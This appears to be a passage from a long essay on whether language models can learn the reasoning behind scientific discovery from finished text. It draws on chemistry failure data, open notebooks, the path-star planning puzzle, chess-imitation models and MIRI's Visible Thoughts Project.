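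The unpublished notebooks showed much the same habits. Chemists had recorded their failures there, but they had tried only the conditions they thought worth trying. Even a complete archive of failures would therefore leave out anything nobody thought to try, and a model might need its own experiments to learn about it.

Beker and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the Suzuki coupling, a common method for joining carbon atoms. They trained models on more than 10,000 examples from the literature, but the models were no better at choosing reaction conditions than simply picking the most popular ones. The title of their paper begins *Machine learning may sometimes simply capture literature popularity trends*. A human-like prior in chemistry can thus predict well what chemists will do next even when it is a poor guide to what they should do.

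Researchers have also begun training language models on failures. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained a model on reactions from American patents, written as text, and then refined it by reinforcement learning on data with at least 40 times as many failed reactions as successful ones. The refined model was over 10% better at predicting successful reactions than the one trained on patents alone. The team also found that a mix of successes and failures worked better than successes alone. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose a larger version of this test for whole fields.

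One of the two datasets contained no failures. It covered a type of reaction with only a few possible wrong products, so the researchers could work out the failures and generate them. For well-understood chemistry, a model may be able to learn from useful negative examples that no one recorded. The second dataset contained real failures. IBM Research says such data remain scarce because few journals will publish them.

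These studies concern narrow predictions about whether a reaction will work or what it will produce. Knowing that 40 mixtures failed is different from knowing, after the tenth, to try something else. The studies do not test whether records of abandoned projects would teach a model when to give up, which is the ability that Bisht and colleagues think models lack.

### Process that corpora already contain

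Models are trained on more than papers, and other kinds of text contain a good deal of unfinished thinking. Darwin's notebooks, including their false starts, have been in print since 1987. A few chemists have posted their notebooks online as they worked, a practice Jean-Claude Bradley named open-notebook science in 2006.

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone interested to help find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, or 170,000 words, including failed suggestions and the objections that ended them. They succeeded, and the effort became the first of a series of Polymath projects. The comments are a nearly complete public record of how the group found the proof, and they contain much that finished proofs leave out.

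Programmers keep even better records, because the software they use to manage code saves each change with a note about it. On many projects, they also discuss faults in public. Li and colleagues (2023) trained StarCoder, an open model for writing code, on 783 gigabytes of code, 54 gigabytes of discussions of faults and requests, and 32 gigabytes of saved changes. About a tenth of the training data was therefore a record of people working on programs rather than the programs themselves.

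Help forums are another source, and their answers may explain how to diagnose a problem. Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites had about 5% of the weight in the Pile, an open corpus that Gao and colleagues released in 2020, compared with 14% for biomedical papers from PubMed Central and 9% for arXiv preprints, which are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much of a whole general corpus shows people working something out. It is probably a small share but a large number of tokens. The first Polymath discussion is perhaps 230,000 tokens long, or about one part in 26 million of Olmo 3's first-stage training text. But if only 0.1% of that training text showed people working something out, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or roughly 25,000 discussions of that length.

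The strong form of premise 2 in the argument against learning discovery from text, that corpora contain little of the process, is therefore doubtful for programming and at least partly wrong for mathematics. It is more plausible for laboratory science, where people mostly talk through their problems in meetings that nobody records. Many of the written records also remain on paper. The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs* lists the notebooks in which Krebs recorded his discovery of the citric acid cycle, but a model can't learn from notebooks that nobody has transcribed.

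Researchers often leave comments in the source files of technical papers, which can include notes to colleagues and passages they decided to cut. Touvron and colleagues (2023) report that they deleted such comments when they prepared the training data for LLaMA, a language model from Meta. This was probably sensible, since most comments are clutter, but it also removed some of the few traces of how the papers were written.

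Private records have their own distortions. According to The New York Review of Books, some entries in Darwin's notebooks seem unselfconscious, while others are rehearsals for arguments with hostile readers. He was working out how to present the theory while still developing it.

### Recording decisions during the work

Dunbar found that scientists forget their reasoning within days, which suggests that anyone who wants a record of it has to make one at the time. Several proposals from 2026 would create such records for research that uses AI, mainly so that other people can check it.

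Trattner's *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (2026) points out that journals ask authors whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced, even though AI systems now help researchers decide what to study. He proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it had suggested, or which of them the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected. The network has published a protocol called TRACE for recording such decisions. Bisht and colleagues want every AI-generated hypothesis entered in a central registry before anyone tests it. This would at least reveal how many ideas failed for each one that succeeded.

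Such records would be easier to keep than Dunbar's tapes. When a biologist plans an experiment with a language model, the conversation leaves a written record of the options, including the rejected ones and sometimes the reasons. As more scientists plan research this way, more of the reasoning that used to be lost after a meeting will exist as text, although most of it will be in private logs.

Researchers may write differently if they know a journal will publish the record. A scientist who has to justify each decision to reviewers has a reason to leave out hunches and make a lucky guess look like a plan, as authors already do in papers. A record that stayed private for some years, as Darwin's notebooks did, might be more candid, but reviewers couldn't use it to check the work when the work came out.

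## Why finished solutions can fail to teach the search behind them

A corpus contains far more finished solutions than records of how people found them. In principle, a model could learn how to find solutions by studying enough finished ones. Xiang, Snell and colleagues argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) that this works for easy problems but not for hard ones. A textbook's answer to a routine algebra exercise gives the steps in the order a student would take them, so a model that learns to write such answers also learns the method. The published answer to a hard problem usually leaves out the search, in which the solver tried various steps and compared where they led before choosing.

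### Thoughts that never reach the page

Xiang and colleagues describe the production of a hard solution as

q → z₁ → … → zₖ → (s₁, …, sₙ, a).

Here q is the question, z₁ to zₖ are the thoughts the solver had while working on it, s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the written solution, and a is the answer. Only the question, the steps and the answer appear in the corpus. The thoughts, including the failed attempts, are unwritten reasoning.

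For easy problems, they write the probability of an answer as

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, q) dS.

The letter p is probability under the process that produced the data, and the vertical bar means "given". The product sign ∏ multiplies the probabilities of the steps from t = 1 to n, each given the question and the steps before it. S is the whole chain of steps, and the integral adds up the results for every possible chain. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". So an answer is likely if it follows from chains of steps that people are likely to write, and each step depends only on the question and the steps already written.

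For hard problems, the thoughts take over that role:

p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | z₁, …, zₖ, q) ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ.

Z is the whole chain of thoughts, and the product now runs from t = 1 to k. The thoughts come one at a time, followed by the steps and the answer together.

A model that learns from finished solutions has to learn the left-hand side without seeing any z. This is possible in principle, because a good enough next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. But before writing the first step, the model would in effect have to account for all the thinking that might have led to it, and Xiang and colleagues point out that this can require any amount of computation. The second expression shows why the task is difficult, but it does not prove that any particular model will fail.

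Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts with a finite set of points in a plane, with no three on the same line. A line passes through one of them, the pivot, and turns clockwise until it meets another point. That point becomes the new pivot, and the line keeps turning. The problem is to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

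The solution starts with a line that splits the other points as evenly as possible. When the pivot changes, the old pivot ends up on the side that the new one has just left, so the number of points on each side never changes. Every other point also has a line through it that divides the points this way, and the windmill's line will eventually be parallel to that one. Two different parallel lines can't both divide the points the same way, so the two must be the same line, and the windmill has reached that point. Since the windmill never stops turning, it will reach each point again and again.

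Every step is elementary, yet very few contestants solved the problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried arguments based on graph theory or the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings. The instruction to halve the points looks arbitrary until the end of the proof, so the writer has to know the whole argument before writing the first sentence.

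Xiang and colleagues add that the proof is widely available online, with almost no discussion of why the other approaches fail. This is an impression rather than a count, and there are exceptions. In a popular 2019 video, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson works through small cases before reaching the idea behind the proof. But bare proofs probably far outnumber such accounts.

### A puzzle with one hard step

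In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a puzzle in which nearly all the difficulty lies in the first step. Critics had often complained that small errors add up, since a model that errs on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200. Bachmann and Nagarajan objected that this assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, and they suspected that training could fail to teach even that.

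The puzzle uses a path-star graph, which has numbered points, or nodes, arranged in arms around a centre. Suppose there are five arms of five nodes each, not counting the centre. The centre is 17, and one arm runs 42, 8, 63, 5, 91. The model receives all 25 connections in shuffled order, written as pairs such as "63 5" and "17 42", followed by the start, 17, and the goal, 91. It must write the path from 17 to 91. Every puzzle has new numbers, so remembering old paths doesn't help. A person would probably begin at 91, find the connection that leads to it, and work back to 42.

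During training, the model gets the correct earlier nodes before it predicts each new one, even if it would have got them wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When predicting 63, the model already has 17, 42 and 8, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the other end. The same shortcut works for 8, 5 and 91. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

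The shortcut doesn't work for 42, because five connections start at 17. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the arm back from 91. The later nodes spell out that arm, so they could have helped the model learn to trace it. But once the shortcut predicts them perfectly, their penalty is zero and they no longer change the model.

That leaves only the first node to learn from. If the model could use any of ten operations at each of the four steps back from 91 to 42, there would be 10,000 combinations. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's simplified account, only one combination would work, and a model that got three of the four steps right would do no better than one that got none right.

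A model that has learned only the shortcut gives each of the five possible first nodes a probability of 1/5. Its penalty for that node is −ln(1/5) = ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, the unit for penalties that use natural logarithms. Its penalty for each of the other four is zero, so the average is

ln(5)/5 ≈ 0.32 nats per node.

When the model has to write a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it finds the right path one time in five. Its average loss is misleading because a model that gave every correct node a probability of 72% would have the same average, which makes the score look like decent partial knowledge. Longer arms make the average even more misleading. With 20 nodes in each arm, it falls to 0.08 nats, although the puzzle is harder.

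Bachmann and Nagarajan found this behaviour in a small transformer (the design behind most language models), in a pretrained GPT-2, and in Mamba, which has a different design. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape until it got all of them right, but on new graphs of the same shape it did no better than picking an arm at random. To check their explanation, they gave the trained models a wrong first node. In almost all settings, the models followed the wrong arm to its end.

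### Changes that make the puzzle learnable

Reversing the path solves the problem. If the model has to write 91 first and finish at the centre, each node follows from the one before. Even models trained from scratch learned to write the path in this order.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier nodes with blanks during training, so the model had to predict the whole path at once and could not use the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) counts successes in 5 of the pair's 15 reported experiments.

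A milder version is to have the model predict a few tokens ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms. Models that predicted only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, while models that predicted the next two reached 100% after half a million examples. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer model, the extra prediction leads the model to start at the goal and trace backwards.

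Predicting ahead also helped on a tree that branches at every node, where the shortcut is useless, so it must do more than block the shortcut. The benefit varied widely across more realistic tasks. On 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%, but on the number game Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, have already been trained with this method.

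Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept ordinary next-token training but changed the training text. They copied a later piece of the path and inserted it, between markers, before the first node. The inserted piece serves as one of Xiang and colleagues' missing thoughts. On graphs with short arms, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even with 20 arms. On graphs with two longer arms, it rose from 50% to 91%, provided the model first wrote its own guess at a later piece of the path.

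Text diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order, learn to work backward without help. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) observed their models filling in the path from the goal to the start. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports near-perfect accuracy for such models, but finds that their training is unstable.

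### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the failure would affect harder tasks, such as writing a story whose backstory has to set up its ending. They did not test this, and later work suggests that the failure depends on details of the puzzle.

In his 2024 paper, Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first node, and they still failed. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut does not cause the failure by interfering with learning it. The puzzle became much easier when he kept each arm's connections in order, so part of the difficulty comes from shuffling them.

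Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got standard models to solve small graphs with several minor changes. He hid some of the earlier nodes, mixed arms of different lengths, set goals partway along an arm, or trained on branching trees. Each change gives the model easier versions of the task, so it can learn to trace back one step before it has to trace back four. Some of the changes leave the shortcut available, so removing it is not necessary. Frydenlund concludes that the problem is unlikely to be as serious in complex tasks. But none of his methods worked well on larger graphs, so they show that next-token training can teach the skill, but not that it does so efficiently.

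Trainin and colleagues also found that next-token models can learn the puzzle, although the number of examples they need grows steeply with the size of the graph. Training the models to predict the list of connections as well as the path was critical. This is relevant to base models, which also train on every token of a text, not only the answer.

The failure can disappear if the model memorises the graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on the individual connections of one huge graph and on the paths to some of its goals. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models then chose the right first node for goals whose paths they had never seen, in some cases with 100% accuracy. This worked even when the path training covered only the first node. The models had learned similar representations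 for nodes in the same arm, although this grouping was not explicit in any example. This contradicts the claim that a model learns only what is explicit in its corpus, at least for simple relations among facts it has memorised.

When the graph is in the prompt, larger models do only slightly better than smaller ones. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first node and recorded the longest arms on which each model beat chance.

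| Model and method | Nodes per arm |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained further on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and no reasoning trace | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the backward path first | 20 (the longest tried) |

The models in the last row needed only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never beat chance, but some models trained on shorter arms could handle those lengths. The models could therefore carry out a longer search than they could discover from final answers alone. Written intermediate steps largely remove this difficulty, and developers can obtain them by inferring the missing thoughts or by using reinforcement learning.

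### What this implies for varied text

The puzzle's list of connections fully determines the correct path, whereas nobody can recover a stirring speed from a laboratory protocol that never mentions it. The puzzle data contains enough information to work out the method, but training still fails to find it. Records of intermediate steps would fix this, but more complete records of facts would not.

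The result also means that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has learned how people produced a text. Suppose a model gives the opening idea of a 150-token proof of the windmill problem a probability of 1 in 1,000, then predicts everything after it perfectly. Its total penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which averages 0.046 nats per token. That average is close to a perfect score of zero, but the model would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce the proof.

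Models trained on ordinary text may not fail in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model graphs of one size, with meaningless labels, no easier versions and no examples of anyone working backwards. An ordinary corpus contains problems at every level of difficulty. The windmill proof depends on finding a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes, and books on competition mathematics teach this technique by name, beginning with simple cases. A model could learn the technique from these books and try it on the windmill problem, much as Frydenlund's models learned to trace long arms by starting with short ones.

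Varied training does not reliably solve this problem, however. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, on 50 graphs with 25 arms. The model had 16 attempts at each graph and never produced a correct path. Random guessing would pick the right arm at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. The paper attributes the failure to the model's prior, which put most of the probability on a wrong arm. The scoring also required every node of a long path to be correct, so mistakes made after choosing the right arm may explain some of the failures.

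Even on ordinary reasoning tasks, models seem to plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's upcoming tokens from its internal state as it wrote a reasoning trace. The top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later ones. A model may not need a full plan at the start if it can write out its reasoning, but it does need one if it has to write a polished proof from the first line.

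Tasks that resemble research more closely show a weaker version of the same problem. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models invent new combinations of known facts, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of "sneakers" first, although it comes last. In the simplest such task, the model writes two items and then the thing that connects them. Models trained to predict the next token did produce new combinations, but they produced fewer original ones and copied more from the training data than models trained to predict several tokens at once. Reversing the order doesn't always help, because in some tasks, such as finding three mutually connected items, no order makes the choice easy.

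A scientific paper most resembles the path-star puzzle when the hard decision comes first and the rest follows from it. Once a paper on the urea cycle mentions ornithine, a model can predict much of what comes next from ordinary biochemistry. Training on those easier sentences does little to teach the model why anyone would try ornithine.

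## Whether predicting text recovers the reasoning behind it

To predict the word "ornithine" before it first appears in the paper, a model would need some substitute for the months of experiments that led Krebs to it. Training cannot supply one if a model acquires only what its corpus states, which is premise 3 of the argument against learning discovery from text. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued almost the opposite, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so training on prediction can reward abilities that the writers never had.

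### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists number triples, each with the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that works from left to right receives 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes of several hundred digits, a laptop can write such a line in moments, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the product. Predicting text perfectly can therefore require more ability than the writer had.

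*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes this point formally. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers usually assume, no efficient program can predict such documents token by token, but an efficient program can produce them perfectly if it is allowed to fill in the parts in any order.

The difficulty comes from the order of the text, not from missing information. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), models read lines that give two primes below 100,000 and then their product, either forwards or backwards. There are about 46 million such pairs, so if all are equally likely, an ideal predictor has a total penalty of ln(46 million), or about 17.6 nats per line, in either direction. The whole penalty falls on whichever part the predictor reads first, because the primes determine the product and the product determines the primes. If a model does worse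 backwards, the difference measures computation that it failed to do. On ordinary language, the paper reports a consistent but small advantage for reading forwards, so texts in which direction matters as much as it does here are probably rare.

Yudkowsky also gives more realistic examples. To predict the results section of a scientific paper from its methods, a model has to predict what happened in the experiment. A model also has a fixed amount of computation per token to predict a passage that an author may have spent days writing. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

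The pseudonymous writer janus had made a related claim in *Simulators* (2022), that what a model can learn from many people's writing is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum" rather than by the ablest of them. Together, their texts might reveal something that none of them knew, though janus added that extracting it may be hard.

### What training finds

In a reply to Yudkowsky, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predictors are not limited to human-level ability but found the argument for this weak, because the ideal solution to a training task reveals little about what training will produce. People would gain a great deal by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody learns to do it. A model with limited computation will tend to use it where it reduces the penalty most, and factoring huge numbers reduces the penalty little for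 the computation it takes.

Yudkowsky answered that the essay rebutted only the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The two disagree less than they seem to. Both reject premise 3 as a limit on what prediction could teach, but they don't show how much any actual training run learns.

A discussion of hash functions below the essay illustrates how far text prediction can fall short of recovering the process behind a text. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code. Computing the code is easy, but working back from it to the text is practically impossible. Suppose a corpus contains many pairs of codes and texts, with the code first. A short script could produce realistic pairs by choosing a text, computing its code and then writing the code first. Next-token training doesn't reward this method, because the model has to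 predict each code in the corpus before it receives the text. The model does best by giving every possible character of the code the same probability and then writing an unrelated text, so it ends up worse at producing such pairs than the script.

Limited computation can also lead a model to recover the writer's process. Kulveit argued that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that causes it. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, a model can predict the pupil's answers by adding without carrying. Kulveit was objecting to Yudkowsky, who compares a model that predicts human mistakes to an actress who works out which errors a character will make without being prone to them herself.

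Even a model that predicts well may have found a different process from the writer's. For two candidate processes, A and B, Bayes's rule gives

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B give the text the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the text doesn't change the odds between them. For example, a child who counts on her fingers and a child who has memorised the sum will both write that 7 + 5 = 12, and we can tell them apart by their written answers only if we give them a sum that the second child hasn't memorised.

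### Games as a test

Chess and Go are a cleaner test than prose. A game record lists the moves, and sometimes the players' ratings and clock times, but not the rules or the moves the players considered and rejected.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games between people. Allie learned the rules well enough that its first choice was legal 99.9% of the time in games of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play. Its first choice was legal 96.6% of the time when the king was in check, which leaves few legal moves. Training on the results of the games alone also taught it to judge who was winning, and its judgements predicted results about as well as those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

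Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, looked inside Maia-3, a newer network that predicts human moves. They found features that respond to forks, where one piece attacks two others, and to pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Neither term appears in the move lists. Premise 3 is therefore false for rules and tactical patterns, which affect the moves in almost every game. A plan that one player worked out for one position is harder to recover.

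### Strong players are harder to imitate

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first Maia networks, each of which predicts the moves of online chess players in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The ratings work like the Elo scale, on which a 100-point advantage gives an expected score of about 64% and a 400-point advantage about 91%. Maia predicts a move directly from the position, without searching through the moves that might follow.

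Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, observe that the weakest Maia chess networks seem to outplay the people they imitate when they always choose the move with the highest predicted probability. Weak players make many mistakes that other players don't share, and the most popular move avoids these. But from one rating band to the next, the networks improve much less than the players do. The network trained on players rated 1900 is hundreds of points weaker than they are, except in the fastest games, where people also have little time to plan. Go programs that imitate top players have likewise only reached a middling expert level.

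Jacob and colleagues then added 50 steps of search. Each step starts from the current position s and follows a line of play, choosing at every turn the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · τ(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average evaluation after move a in the lines tried so far, and τ(s, a) is the probability the imitation network gives that move. N(s) is the number of tries from this position, and N(s, a) is the number of those that used a. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well, moves that people often play, and moves it has rarely tried. A larger c keeps the search closer to the human-like prior τ. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

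The table shows how often each network predicted the move a person actually played.

| Players | Network alone | Best result with search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 0.2 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 0.5 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 1.1 |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 0.7 |

The search's move probabilities and its estimates of who was winning both came from human games, so the search added only the rules and more computation. The gains are slightly overstated because they are the best of five settings of c, and the gain for 1100-rated players is close to the margin of error.

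The pattern is what one would expect if stronger players plan further ahead and the networks miss part of that planning. The results for different time limits also fit this explanation. For 1900-rated players, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in the slowest games, although the second figure is uncertain by about half a point.

However, search may improve the predictions simply because it reduces blunders. Strong players and players with more time also blunder less, regardless of how they think. The results show that calculation supplies something the networks lacked, but not that people calculate in the same way. Too much search also made the predictions worse. With the smallest c, the 1900 network won about 94% of its games against the version without search but predicted only 52.4% of human moves. Too much search may be why the original Maia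 paper found that search tended to hurt prediction.

Zhang and colleagues measured the missing strength directly, in 7,483 online games against people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed as follows:

| Version of Allie | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone, playing at its opponent's level | 2136 |
| Network alone, set to a 2500 rating and always playing its top move | 2260 |
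| Same amount of search for every move | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 2528 |

Asking the network to play like a strong player was therefore not enough. The last two versions did the same amount of search on average, but the last one allocated it according to thinking times that Allie had learned to predict from the players' clocks. The clocks record only how long players thought, not what they thought about, but allocating search this way seems to have added about 200 points.

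Both kinds of search raised Allie's overall accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Accuracy counts every move equally, so the few that decide a game barely affect it. A model can therefore score well on average and still fail at the hard step, as in the path-star puzzle.

A better network can provide some of the benefit of search without searching. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves on the same test positions without search, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as Allie. Its advantage grows with the players' ratings. A single pass through a network can therefore predict some of what earlier networks missed, but this result doesn't show how well Maia-3 plays or how much search would add to it.

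### Strong play without search

Other networks play very well without search, but their training signal did not come from people. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in them. The 15.3 billion evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these evaluations. The network played by scoring each legal move once and picking the best, and it reached an online rating of 2895 against people.

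The chess engine Stockfish evaluates positions by searching, but the network was trained only on the resulting evaluations. So a network can learn a good approximation of a hidden process from its outputs alone. The approximation was incomplete, as the network's rating against other programs was 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish setting that produced its training data.

Allie is similar in size to Ruoss and colleagues' network and also learned from positions in online human games, but its best rating without search was more than 600 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because their network runs once for every legal move, while Allie runs once per turn. Still, much of the gap is probably due to their different training targets. Human games gave Allie one move per position, which may be a mistake, while Stockfish gave the other network a fairly accurate value for every legal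 move.

Training on evaluations of the rejected moves improved performance. In a smaller experiment, a network that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while one that learned the values of all legal moves solved 83%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, since including the rejected moves yields about 29 times as many examples from the same positions.

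Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, learns from games it plays against itself. During these games, a network guides a search, and the network then learns to predict which moves the search explored most. Monroe and colleagues used such games to train a network that chooses each move in a single pass. It is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network on the same scale.

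### Looking ahead inside a network

These networks might rely on a stock of patterns, or they might work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that Leela's network works out future moves. In positions with a single best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the network's activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose, so the network was using this information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but this depends heavily on the position.

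*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override the result of its look-ahead before it outputs a move. Testing only the final answer can therefore underestimate how much of a process a model has learned.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested how well single-pass play finds forced checkmates of different lengths, using the network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374. To solve a puzzle, the network has to find every move of the checkmate. The last column is a rough estimate of how often it finds the first move, calculated by dividing each success rate by the one in the row above. This assumes that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after one correct move.

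| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Looking further ahead gets steadily harder when the amount of computation is fixed. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by self-play, still without search. Its success rate at mate in four rose to about 81%, but its playing strength rose by at most 17 points. In the newly solved positions, the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training recovered no solution that the original network had given less than about a 5% probability.

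Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the network on puzzles alone. It solved more puzzles than any other version but lost about 260 points of playing strength, so skill at finding hidden winning moves is only part of playing well. They avoid the term "grandmaster", which others have used for such networks, because the networks' ratings come from fast online games or from matches between programs.

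The evidence for look-ahead comes from Leela, which learned from the results of billions of searches, so none of this shows that human records alone can teach a network to look ahead. For most sciences, a language model's training text contains nothing comparable to those results.

### When a model can recover hidden steps

A model can recover a hidden process only if it has enough data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares the problem to learning mathematics from a master's polished proofs instead of from the thinking behind them. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a simple version in which the learner must find a rule that produces an answer when applied repeatedly. Because the rule is the same at every step, the learner does not necessarily need more examples when the chain of steps is longer.

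This encouraging result does not cover every case. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that a learner who receives only final answers can make more mistakes as the chain of reasoning steps gets longer. For a broad class of rules, showing the learner every step removes this effect. For some simple rules, finding the rule from final answers alone can take an impractical amount of computation, even with enough examples.

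In chess, quite a small amount of data can reveal planning. On the moves of 1900-rated players, Jacob and colleagues measured an average penalty of 1.440 nats for the network alone and 1.418 with search. Each move therefore favours the version with search by 0.022 nats on average. If the two started level, the odds would reach 100 to 1 after about

ln(100) / 0.022 ≈ 210 moves,

which is five or six games. The network had trained on roughly 10 million, so a shortage of evidence does not explain why it missed the planning. More plausibly, it was too small to work out the plans in a single pass, or training did not find a way to do so.

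That calculation compares only two explanations, and a researcher had to propose search as one of them before making the comparison. Chess also makes the comparison easy because its rules and aim are known. A biochemistry paper usually fits many accounts of how its authors chose their experiment, and if those accounts predict the same words, more papers of the same kind won't show which is right. Clock readings helped Allie because they were a second kind of evidence about the thinking behind the moves. Dated notebook entries could provide similar evidence about the reasoning in a laboratory.

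The amount of computation per prediction also matters. A model may be able to complete a process of one or two steps in a single pass, but success on the mate puzzles falls quickly as the number of steps grows. A model can get more computation by searching or by writing out intermediate steps, and developers can train it on thoughts another model has generated.

Models are most likely to recover reasoning that recurs in thousands of texts, takes few steps, and produces different text than other reasoning would. A chemist's usual reasons for drying a solvent probably meet these conditions. Krebs's decision to try ornithine is a harder case because it happened once and many different trains of thought could have led to it.

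## Ways of supplying the missing reasoning

Developers have tried to add the reasoning that training text leaves out. They can ask people to write down their thoughts, have a model infer the thoughts behind existing texts, or reward a model for correct answers and let it find its own steps.

### Asking people to write down their thoughts

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million in prizes for a dataset of written thoughts. Its Visible Thoughts Project asked writers for interactive adventure stories, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. The writers also had to record the dungeon master's thoughts at each step. In MIRI's example, the player hears a shout and asks a roommate about it. Before writing the roommate's reply, the writer notes who shouted, why, and how much of this the roommate knows.

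The thoughts had to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI mainly wanted a model whose thinking people could read and change. If an operator edited a thought and the story changed to match, that would suggest the model was using the thought. MIRI expected that such training might also make models more capable, but that was not the goal.

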